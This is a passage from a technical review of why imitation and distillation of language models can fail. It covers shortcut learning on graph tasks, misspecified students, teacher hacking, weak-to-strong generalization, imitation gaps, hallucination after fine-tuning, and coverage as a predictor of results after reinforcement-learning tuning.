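The guarantee also depends on training finding the right student. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple task in which training fails to find that student, even though it exists.

The task uses a graph in which several paths lead outwards from a central node, like the spokes of a wheel. The input lists the connections in random order, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given goal at the end of one spoke. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one node leads to each node along the spoke.

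Training on correct text provides a shortcut. Once the model is given the first node on the correct spoke, it can find each later node by looking up the previous one in the list, without using the goal. Only the choice of the first node requires planning. To learn that choice, the model would have to discover the whole backward search from feedback on a single token, which is right only if every step of the search is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

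Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 of these graphs. All three reached perfect accuracy on the training data, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a spoke at random. When given a random first node, a model nearly always followed that node's spoke to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

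Such a model can score quite well on next-token prediction. With five spokes of four nodes each, it chooses the right first node 20% of the time and gets the other three right whenever it is given the correct preceding text. It therefore predicts 80% of tokens correctly on the teacher's text but writes only 20% of paths correctly.

This failure differs from the accumulation of errors because the model makes only one mistake, at the very start, and everything after it follows correctly from that wrong choice. Limited capacity isn't the cause, because models with the same architectures could learn the task when the training data gave the path in reverse. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points out that the two failures can combine in longer tasks, because an early token that the model never learned to predict can lead to a series of further errors.

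Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. Models trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could not learn the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent.

Worked solutions can avoid this problem if they include the planning before the step that depends on it. The risk is greater when a teacher's solution omits the planning. For example, a geometry proof may begin with an extra line and no explanation of why it was drawn. A student could learn to complete such proofs from that point without learning how to find the line.

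### When the student cannot represent the teacher

A small student may have no parameter setting that reproduces a large teacher. Rohatgi and colleagues give this as an example of misspecification, and they show that next-token training can then produce a bad student even though a good one is available.

An example from one of their proofs is easy to follow with specific numbers. Suppose that training can produce only two students, P and Q, and that only the teacher's exact response to a problem is correct. Both students copy the teacher perfectly on most problems. P fails on a rare type that makes up 0.1% of problems, because it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 10%. Q handles the rare type perfectly, but it gets the first token wrong 20% of the time on a common type that makes up 23% of problems.

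| | Accuracy | Average loss per response, 10 tokens | Average loss per response, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student P | 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Student Q | 95.4% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When responses have 10 tokens, P has the lower loss, so training selects it. When they have 100 tokens, training selects Q, even though it makes 46 times as many mistakes as P. P's loss rises with length because P gives a low probability to every token of the rare responses, while Q's loss comes from a single token regardless of length. More training data would not change this, since these are the exact average losses.

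Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage with an approximation factor, C:

student's squared distance from the teacher ≤ C × (best possible squared distance) + sampling error

The distance is the Hellinger distance over whole responses, which limits how far the student's score can fall below the teacher's. The sampling error disappears with enough data, but the first term doesn't. If C is 1, training finds the best student available. For ordinary next-token training, C can grow in proportion to response length, and it has no upper limit if students can give the teacher's tokens extremely low probabilities.

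Suppose the best available student is at a distance of 0.001 from the teacher, which guarantees a score within 0.1 points of the teacher's. If C is 2,000, training may produce a student at a distance of 0.045, which weakens the guarantee to 4.5 points. If the best student is at a distance of 0.01, the guarantee weakens from 1 point to 45.

This growth depends on what the student gets wrong. Foster and colleagues show that length does no harm if the best student is close to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure. This divergence becomes very large when the student almost never writes something that the teacher does write. P does not meet this condition because of the rare problems.

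### Whether a better loss could fix it

Switching to a different per-token loss would not solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that fits the student one step at a time, there are cases where C grows at least in proportion to length, even with unlimited data. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. However, their proof uses students with separate parameters for each step, unlike real language models, and the best student in it is almost perfect. With 100 tokens, its squared distance from the teacher is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so making that 100 times larger would have no practical effect. The barrier rules out a better general guarantee, but it isn't evidence that token-by-token losses do badly in practice. The example of P and Q is more worrying in practice because the difference in accuracy is large.

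Methods that evaluate whole responses can keep C constant. One such method, the ρ-estimator, compares every pair of possible students by the probabilities they assign to the teacher's complete responses, and it limits how much any one response can count. In the example, this limit would stop the rare problems from outweighing everything else. But comparing every pair takes far too much computation for a large model.

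A method that needs less computation may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simple kind of language model that predicts each token from a fixed set of features. They show that, if a standard assumption in cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant, or even limit it to very slow growth with length, for every such model. The assumption is that it is hard to recover a hidden pattern of ones and zeros from noisy clues. An efficient algorithm might still achieve something in between, such as a C that grows with the square root of length. For models with only two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce C by fitting blocks of several tokens at once, but the computation required rises steeply with block size.

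The hardness result applies only when the student learns from the teacher's text alone. A developer who distils their own model can also use its token probabilities, which might make an efficient method possible. Rohatgi and colleagues describe two methods that use these probabilities to keep C constant, but they don't expect either to be practical.

The guarantee by Foster and colleagues therefore does not apply directly to a small student of a large teacher, and adding more of the teacher's solutions may not close the gap. How much this matters depends on what the student can't reproduce. If it misses some of the teacher's range of phrasing, it may still answer just as many questions correctly, but if it lacks the capacity for a type of reasoning, it may learn to begin solutions that it can't finish.

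## When the teacher is the wrong thing to copy

Even a student with enough capacity to match its teacher exactly may do badly if the teacher makes mistakes or relies on information the student won't have. Either fault would undermine the third premise, that the teacher is the right thing for this student to copy.

### A flawed teacher and a fixed set of responses

During training, a student could get closer to its teacher while getting further from the true distribution, meaning the responses the developer wants and the teacher is supposed to represent. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking.

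Suppose good summaries of news articles mention a date 50% of the time. The teacher mentions one 70% of the time, and the student starts at 20%. As the student's rate rises towards the teacher's, it also gets closer to the rate in good summaries until it reaches 50%. After that, getting closer to the teacher takes it further from that rate.

Developers can't normally measure the distance from the true distribution, so Tiapkin and colleagues used an oracle model, Flan-T5-XL (three billion parameters), to define that distribution. The teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) both trained first on a small set of the oracle's responses. The student then made 50 passes over the same teacher-written summaries of 200,000 news articles, learning to match the teacher's token probabilities. On articles outside the training set, the team tracked the forward KL from the teacher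 to the student and from the oracle to the student.

The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The rise was at most about one nat, on a distance of around 19.

This differs from overfitting, because the student kept matching the teacher more closely even on new articles. A much smaller student, with 77 million parameters, did overfit when trained to imitate the same teacher.

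Teacher hacking disappeared when the teacher wrote new summaries for every pass, or when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities. It also did not appear in the first one to three passes over fixed data. Replacing 10% of the training text with fresh output from the student was enough to stop the rise, and replacing 50% avoided the effect completely.

The variety of the articles mattered too. Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of summaries the same but used half or a fifth as many articles, with two or five summaries of each. The student ended up further from the oracle, but the training loss and the distance from the teacher barely changed, so a developer watching only the imitation loss would not have noticed. The same thing happened in an instruction-following task but not in translation, perhaps because the sentences to translate were already short and alike.

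Teacher hacking may be detectable without an oracle. With fresh data, the distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales, but with fixed data it departed from that line when teacher hacking occurred.

These results are weaker evidence against the third premise than the name "teacher hacking" suggests. The students trained on fresh data copied the same flawed teacher, yet they kept getting closer to the oracle. The harm came from training repeatedly on a fixed set of responses, so a developer could avoid it without finding a better teacher.

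Tiapkin and colleagues also used small models, and they measured success by distance from another model rather than by a task score, so they did not test whether teacher hacking reduces the number of problems a student solves. A student can move away from a distribution without making more mistakes, as student X did in the earlier example with two correct wordings. Kopiczko and colleagues' students even solved more problems after 32 passes over the same solutions.

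### Teachers that favour wrong solutions

In mathematics, a developer can check the teacher's final answers and discard the wrong solutions before training. This doesn't help when the student writes the solutions and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. If the teacher favours a wrong solution, training will push the student towards it.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, measured how often this happens. Small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 students wrote 16 responses to each problem, with larger models from the same families as teachers. For each response, the team computed the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. A lower value means a lower distillation loss. They then reported how often a wrong response had a lower value than a correct response to the same problem.

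| Student and teacher | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 23–27% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | 22–26% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 36–39% | 48% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 32B | 35–38% | 50% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are broad tests of knowledge. Choosing between a right and a wrong response at random would give 50%, and the Qwen3 teachers scored below that on SuperGPQA. Larger teachers helped only slightly in mathematics, and on SuperGPQA the largest Qwen3 teacher did worse than the smallest.

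But the measure is a ratio, so a wrong response can score well just because the student was unlikely to write it. The measure also sums logarithms over tokens, which tends to penalize long responses, whether right or wrong. The percentages therefore show how often the training signal points the wrong way, not how often the teacher would write the wrong answer. Zhan and colleagues attribute the problem to teachers being unfamiliar with how their students reason.

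### Style without ability

In early 2023, several open-source projects trained small models on conversations with ChatGPT and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, checked these reports by training student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of similar data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students did no better on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving than before the training, and some did worse.

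The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, and the trained model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. In one example, a student explained a reinforcement learning method in ChatGPT's format and tone, but the content was completely wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training and 15 after training on the general conversations. After training on about 6,000 similar question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT, it scored 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31.

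Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open-source developers should build better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones. Later work on reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning, overturned the general pessimism about imitation. Anthropic now treats unauthorised distillation of its models as an attack to detect and prevent, which it would have little reason to do if student models copied only style.

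Since 2023, base models had improved and datasets had grown. Even at only 1,000 tokens each, Liu and colleagues' 2.2 million responses would contain about 15 times as many tokens as the largest 2023 training set. Their data also covered only mathematics and programming, so training on it was closer to the narrow imitation that already worked in 2023.

The content of the data probably matters too. A worked solution divides a hard problem into steps that the student may already be able to do. The answer to a factual question has no such steps, because a student that doesn't know someone's birthplace can't work it out. The 2023 results are therefore still relevant to factual knowledge, and to any evaluation in which judges can't easily check whether an answer is true.

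### When the student is stronger than the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI reversed the usual arrangement and had small models teach large ones. They wanted to know whether people could supervise future AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels and compared this student with the same large model trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is 60% accurate, the large model trained on correct labels is 90% accurate, and the student is 75% accurate, the student has closed half the gap.

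On language tasks, the students consistently did better than their teachers. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher came close to GPT-3.5's performance when an extra loss term rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. Learning from a weaker teacher worked less well for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, where students with ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap.

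A student can exceed its teacher partly because pretraining has already given it much of the ability it needs, so the labels only have to indicate the task. It can also do so because random mistakes are hard to learn. Suppose a teacher mislabels 20% of examples at random. A perfect imitator gives each correct label a probability of 80%. If it samples its answers, it is no more accurate than the teacher, but if it always gives the most probable answer, it is always right.

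Systematic mistakes don't cancel out in this way. If a teacher never reverses an inequality when multiplying by a negative number, its student will learn the same mistake. In the preference task, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell as students fitted their teachers' labels more closely.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur gave a mathematical account of the improvement in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024):

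student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The result applies to models that predict numbers, with error and disagreement both measured by squared difference. It assumes that the student can represent the truth, and that the average of any two functions it could learn is also one it could learn. A student that can't fit some of the teacher's errors improves on the teacher by at least the amount it fails to fit, so a student that reproduces the teacher perfectly has no guaranteed gain. Disagreement doesn't help in itself, since the student in the theorem imitates the teacher as closely as it can and disagrees only where it has to.

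A weak teacher can also keep a strong student from using all its knowledge. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, describes a model that has more knowledge than the person it imitates. The model gathers information it doesn't need, because the person needed it, then copies the person's worse decision without using its extra knowledge. Developers might then underestimate what the model can do.

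### A teacher that can see the prize

A teacher that makes no mistakes can also be a bad example if it has information the student lacks. Suppose one of two closed boxes contains a prize. Picking the right box gains 1 point and picking the wrong one loses 2. A player can give up 0.2 points to look inside first, which leaves 0.8 after a correct pick. The teacher is given the prize's location, so it never looks and always scores 1.

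The student can't see the prize, so the teacher appears to pick the left or right box at random, each half the time. The student that best fits these demonstrations also guesses, and its average score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5.

| How often the student looks first | Imitation loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 50% of the time | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 90% of the time | 3.00 | 0.67 |
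| Always | infinite | 0.80 |

Looking more often improves the student's score but worsens its imitation loss. More demonstrations or a larger student would not help, and reverse KL would favour guessing just as strongly, because guessing already perfectly matches everything the student can observe of the teacher's behaviour.

The guarantees that link closeness to score don't apply to this student, because they compare two models that have the same information. The loss doesn't reveal the problem either, because its lowest possible value here, 0.69, is the same as it would be if the teacher were choosing at random between "so" and "thus".

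In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between the teacher's and student's behaviour the imitation gap. They prove that the best imitator averages the teacher's behaviour over all situations that look the same to the student. In the box example, it averages "always left" and "always right" into choosing each side half the time.

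Averaging can also produce behaviour that the teacher would never show. In one example, a goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the student can see only a short distance. A sensible student would walk towards one end and turn back if the goal wasn't there. The imitator steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is 10 steps away and the student can see one step ahead, the sensible student needs 19 steps on average to reach the goal, and the imitator needs 91.

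Another of their examples, Poisoned Doors, resembles the box game. One door gives 1 point but needs a long code, which the student can learn only by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 points and the rest take away 2, and only the teacher knows which door is the good one. With four doors, a perfect imitator guesses among the three without a code and averages −0.67. In experiments, pure imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning alone scored 0, and combinations of the two scored no better than −0.17. Weihs and colleagues point out that starting with imitation is worse than not imitating, because the student must first unlearn its guessing and then find the code by chance.

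The paper's own method uses the imitation loss only where a second imitator, trained alongside the student, can predict the teacher's action, and relies on the reward elsewhere. The method scored 1, the best possible result without access to the teacher's information.

The gap also appeared in more realistic tasks. In a 3D simulation where a robot had to find a given type of object, pure imitation succeeded 13.6% of the time and reinforcement learning 31.6%. In a task where the robot had the goal's coordinates, the rates were much closer, at 76.7% and 79.0%. The theory would predict this if the coordinates supply most of what the student would otherwise lack, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

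### Taking one's own guess as evidence

Guessing can also mislead the student about what happens next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a similar game, with a prize in one box and a frog in the other, played by a model that predicts both the expert's choice and the outcome. The expert always opens the box with the prize, so the model learns that opening a box leads to the prize. When the model then chooses a box at random, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

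The student model has treated its own choice as if it were the expert's. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because the expert knew, but the student was guessing, so its choice adds no evidence. The remedy is to treat the student's past actions as interventions, updating on their results but not on the fact that the student chose them.

In a longer game, the error can keep a student from learning. Ortega and colleagues used a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the student tries machine 3 at random and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should drop from 20% to about 8%. But a student that mistakes its own choice for the expert's raises it to 33%, because it counts the choice as evidence that machine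 3 is the best, and that evidence outweighs the loss. In sample runs of 20 rounds, two of three such students settled on a wrong machine. All three students that treated their choices as interventions found the best one.

This delusion is a different problem from exposure bias. A student that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger's corrections, but the delusion remains no matter how capable the student is or how many demonstrations it has. Expert feedback on the student's own actions can remove the delusion, but it doesn't necessarily produce the best behaviour. In the box game, a teacher that sees the prize would correct the student with "left" or "right", never with "look first". Even without the delusion, the student would still guess and average −0.5. The same problem can arise when a model teaches itself using extra information, such as the correct answer.

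The effect is small when the student's input contains what the teacher knew. A mathematics problem usually states everything needed to solve it, so the running case should be fairly safe. But Gao notes that the effect can also occur when teacher and student have identical information and one is better at working things out. If the teacher can do a multiplication without a calculator and the student can't, the student will learn to write down a product when it should have used a calculator.

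### Does imitation teach models to make things up?

The box game suggests how a language model might learn to state falsehoods confidently. Suppose an expert who knows a scientist's date of birth writes a short biography, and the student doesn't know the date. Gao points out that imitating someone with hidden knowledge is mathematically equivalent to guessing the missing fact, then continuing as if it were known. The student would therefore make up a date and state it as confidently as the expert. The student also rarely learns to ask for missing facts, because the expert didn't need to.

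In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested a version of this hypothesis on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each factual question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on sets of correct answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

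The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy peaked on held-out questions, the unknown facts did almost no harm, but after 50 passes over the data they did much more. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. When all of them were unknown, accuracy on questions the original model reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm extended to types of question not in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned to give answers not based on its existing knowledge.

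They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, and wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, but the model that guesses would score higher on a target metric that counts only correct answers.

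Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the main effect in open models but argue for a different cause. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones, but didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts. If the model were learning a general habit of guessing, the form of the new facts shouldn't matter. The team therefore taught it invented facts about places, using either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. The model forgot more real facts as it learned more new ones with realistic names, but it forgot almost nothing when the names were codes, even with a million new facts.

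This suggests that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored in the model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work consistent with this, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Kaplan and colleagues also added a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on known ones fell by only about 2 points. It was trained to answer just as many questions beyond its knowledge, so training on such questions can't by itself explain the 15-point drop.

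Both experiments, however, count mistakes on facts the model had known to some degree, so they mainly test whether it loses knowledge and don't directly measure how often it invents answers. The hypothesis applies more naturally to questions the model could never answer. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports it in those cases, finding that a model's made-up answers tend to resemble the responses given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. Changing those responses, for example to "I don't know", can change how the model answers. Interference could therefore explain why models forget facts, while imitation explains how they respond to questions outside their knowledge.

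Imitating an expert who knows more than the model does can't be the only cause of made-up answers. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested limiting the training responses to facts the student can already recall. They questioned the base model, Qwen3-4B, about each factual claim in 3,468 training responses and removed the claims it could not recall consistently. They then asked the trained students for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims supported by evidence rose from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56% with the filtered responses. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims fell much further, from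 about 9,000 to 2,000. Almost all the refusals were about people for whom the ordinary student had made things up.

Part of this improvement may have come from learning to refuse, since the revised training data could include refusals where too little of a response remained. But in a separate test, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims and again found that training on unknown claims led to more made-up answers. Training on the base model's own responses, another way to avoid unfamiliar facts, did not help. Only 34% of the claims made by a student trained this way were supported, possibly because the responses it learned from already contained falsehoods.

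## Why a better imitator can be a worse starting point for tuning

Tuning uses the student's own rollouts, so the result depends on which problems the student sometimes solves as well as on its average score. The student with the higher score before tuning may therefore not have the higher score after it, contrary to the fourth premise.

### Problems that teach nothing

A student learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, so its learning depends on how often a group contains a success. If the student solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, a group of G rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^G.

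| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

GRPO gives a rare success a large weight, but this helps only after the student has found a solution. A single success among 8 rollouts gets a weight of +2.65, while each success gets only +1 if half the rollouts succeed.

Some developers use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems on which the rollouts all succeed or all fail. This avoids wasting updates, but the student still learns nothing from the discarded problems. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a version of DAPO to Llama3.2-3B, a small model that averaged 2.3 points out of 100 on six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone left it at 2.2. SFT on 889,000 worked solutions raised the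 average to 67.1, and the same version of DAPO then raised it to 68.7. A shortage of successful rollouts would explain why tuning failed without SFT.

Two imaginary students show how this can reverse a ranking. An all-or-nothing student always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. A hit-and-miss student solves each problem 30% of the time.

| | All-or-nothing student | Hit-and-miss student |
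|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 30% |
| Pass@8 | 50% | 94% |
| Groups of 8 that give a signal | 0% | 94% |

A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the all-or-nothing student, but tuning can't improve it because its rollouts for any one problem all get the same reward. The hit-and-miss student's rollouts get different rewards within almost every group, so tuning can compare successes with failures. If tuning makes this student reliable on the problems it sometimes solves, its accuracy could approach 100%.

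Real students rarely have a success rate of exactly zero, and practice on one problem can help with another because the same parameters handle both. Even so, if the all-or-nothing student solved its hard problems 1% of the time, only 8% of its groups on those problems would give a signal.

### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues define a quantity related to Pass@k, the coverage profile, from the probabilities of whole responses. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, it is

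Cov_N = the probability that q(y | x) / p(y | x) ≥ N, when the teacher writes y

This is the share of the teacher's responses that the student is at least N times less likely to write. Despite the name, a low value is good. N acts as a sampling budget. If the student is ten times less likely than the teacher to write a particular solution, it needs about ten attempts to match the teacher's chance of writing it in one.

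Forward KL is the average of log(q / p) over the teacher's responses, while the coverage profile measures how often log(q / p) reaches log N. Students with the same KL can therefore have very different coverage. With a KL of 1 nat, one student might be 2.7 times less likely than the teacher to write each of the teacher's responses, so a few extra attempts would make up the difference. Another might match the teacher on 80% of the responses but be about 150 times less likely to write the other 20%, so even 100 attempts would often miss those.

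Coverage matters most directly for best-of-N sampling, in which the student writes N responses and a checker keeps the best one. When responses are simply right or wrong, this succeeds whenever at least one is right, so its score is Pass@N. Chen and colleagues show that, for any score between 0 and 1,

teacher's score − student's best-of-N score ≤ Cov_M + ε

provided that N is at least 2M log(1/ε) and Cov_M is at most one half. For example, suppose the student is at least 8 times less likely than the teacher to write 5% of the teacher's responses, so that Cov₈ is 0.05. With ε also set to 0.05, the best of 48 attempts scores at most 10 points below a single attempt by the teacher.

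Conversely, for any student and any N of at least 2, there is a reward for which best-of-N scores below the teacher by at least half of Cov₂ₙ (the coverage profile at twice the budget). The proof uses a reward that accepts only responses the student is much less likely to produce than the teacher. But most mathematics checkers accept a correct answer in any wording, so poor coverage of the teacher's text need not reduce the score.

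For example, the earlier student wrote "so" 57% of the time where the teacher wrote it 50% of the time. Over 2,000 such choices, the student is at least 1,000 times less likely than the teacher to produce the exact wording of about 98% of the teacher's responses, even if it never gets an answer wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest a weaker version of coverage that compares only the probabilities of final answers, and by that measure this student would cover the teacher perfectly.

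### When KL improves and coverage gets worse

A low KL does guarantee some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

With a KL of 0.5 nats and N = 64, at most 16% of the teacher's responses are poorly covered. But the bound weakens quickly as KL grows. With a KL of 20 nats, N would have to be about 10⁸⁷ for the bound to fall to 10%. The bound also allows the share of poorly covered responses to rise while KL falls, as long as that share stays below the limit.

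Chen and colleagues built a graph task in which this happens. Each graph has eight layers of four nodes between a start and a goal, and most nodes are dead ends. Two layers offer a choice between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered node, so four paths lead to the goal. In 90% of graphs, the teacher chooses odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. The input reveals which rule applies, but through a pattern too complex for the student to learn during fine-tuning.

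The student was a small transformer already trained on both kinds of graph and a third kind where the teacher chose paths at random. Its KL kept falling during fine-tuning, but its coverage was best partway through, when it handled both rules about equally well. Coverage then worsened as the student fit the common rule more closely and lost the rare one.

A simplified version of the task shows why. Suppose the student can't tell the two kinds of graph apart, and a path counts as correct only if it matches the teacher's.

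| | Follows each rule 50% of the time | Follows the common rule 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| Pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The student that favours the common rule has lower loss and higher accuracy, but it is more likely to fail all eight attempts. If a developer then tuned it only on graphs that need the rare rule, it would start with a 10% success rate instead of the other student's 50%. On the original mixture, however, a student that can't distinguish the graphs scores best by always following the common rule, so the one that already does so 90% of the time has less to learn. Chen and colleagues' experiment measured repeated sampling, not the result of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which checkpoint would have been better after tuning.

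One proposed method chooses between checkpoints by coverage, using only the teacher's text. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The developer then picks the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph task, this method found checkpoints with better Pass@N than the one with the lowest KL.

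### Why imitation often gives good coverage

Next-token training can produce good coverage even when KL is very large. Suppose a teacher writes one response 0.1% of the time, and the student trains on 500 of the teacher's responses. The rare response has a 61% chance of never appearing, and the student with the lowest training loss may then give it zero probability. If it does, the KL is infinite, even though the student misses only 0.1% of what the teacher writes.

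Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If training chooses between K possible students using n responses, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N ≤ constant × log(K / δ) / n

for any N of at least 8. Response length does not appear in the formula. (For real networks, as in the earlier guarantee by Foster and colleagues, a measure of the network's flexibility replaces K.)

The result comes from the logarithm in the loss. If the student is 1,000 times less likely than the teacher to write a training response, its loss on that response is 6.9 nats higher than the teacher's. If this happened on 5% of the training responses, the gap would add 0.35 nats to the average loss per response. With enough data, the student can't recover that much by fitting the other responses better than the teacher does, so training would have produced a different student.

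The theorem assumes that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly and that training finds the setting with the lowest loss. The first assumption fails in the graph task with two rules and may fail for any small student of a large teacher. Chen and colleagues give an example with two possible students, neither of which matches the teacher exactly. One never differs from the teacher by more than a small factor, but training can still produce the other, which has worse coverage.

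The second assumption also matters. For a simple class of language models, one pass of ordinary gradient descent over the data can provably leave coverage that gets worse as responses get longer. Limiting the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

Good coverage of the teacher helps only if the teacher covers correct responses and the tuning problems resemble those used for imitation. Chen and colleagues also say that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are still unknown. Their proofs concern best-of-N sampling, so experiments are needed to test the link to tuning.

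### Scores before and after tuning

Kang and colleagues tested the fourth premise directly by training hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on worked mathematics solutions from stronger models, varying the number and kind of solutions and the number of passes over them. They then tuned the resulting students with GRPO, using three passes over the tuning problems and 16 rollouts per problem. A run took up to five days on eight GPUs. The target metric was average Pass@1 on seven mathematics benchmarks.

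For the Llama model, a straight-line fit to the scores before tuning explained 43% of the variation in the scores after tuning. The earlier scores were therefore weak predictors of a student's final score, but they still ranked the students fairly well. Across the main experiments with Llama and Mistral, their rank correlation with the final scores was between 0.69 and 0.78. If the scores roughly follow normal distributions, choosing the higher scorer of two students would give the better final model about three times in four.

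Training on the same solutions many times was one cause of misleading scores. Mistral's score before tuning kept rising through four passes over the same solutions, but its score after tuning stopped improving beyond two passes. In one comparison on 500 competition problems, Llama students trained on varied, unrepeated solutions scored 5% lower before tuning than students trained on repeated ones, but 5.94% higher after tuning.

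Some repetition still helped. In most experiments, two passes over half the solutions worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after tuning. But the best number of passes for the final model can be lower than the best number for the score before tuning.

Short solutions caused a similar problem. Students trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than those trained on a random selection, but their final scores were significantly lower. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions are easy to learn because they are closer to what the student already writes, but they contain less of the difficult reasoning that tuning could build on. The 8,000-token limit on students' output may also have contributed, since it favours students that write short solutions, while tuning can teach the others to write shorter ones.

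Qwen3-4B-base was the clearest exception to the premise. All the SFT tested substantially improved its score, but in several cases the final model was worse than one tuned without SFT. SFT on the longest solutions, or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest, did improve the final result.

### Better predictors

Kang and colleagues looked for measures that would identify the best starting point without a full tuning run. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the students' final scores.

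| What differed between students | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Kind of solution | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | not used | 0.94 |
| Kind of solution | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not used | 0.98 |

Each row covers only 10 to 17 students, so small differences between the figures mean little. But Pass@64 did better than Pass@1 in every row.

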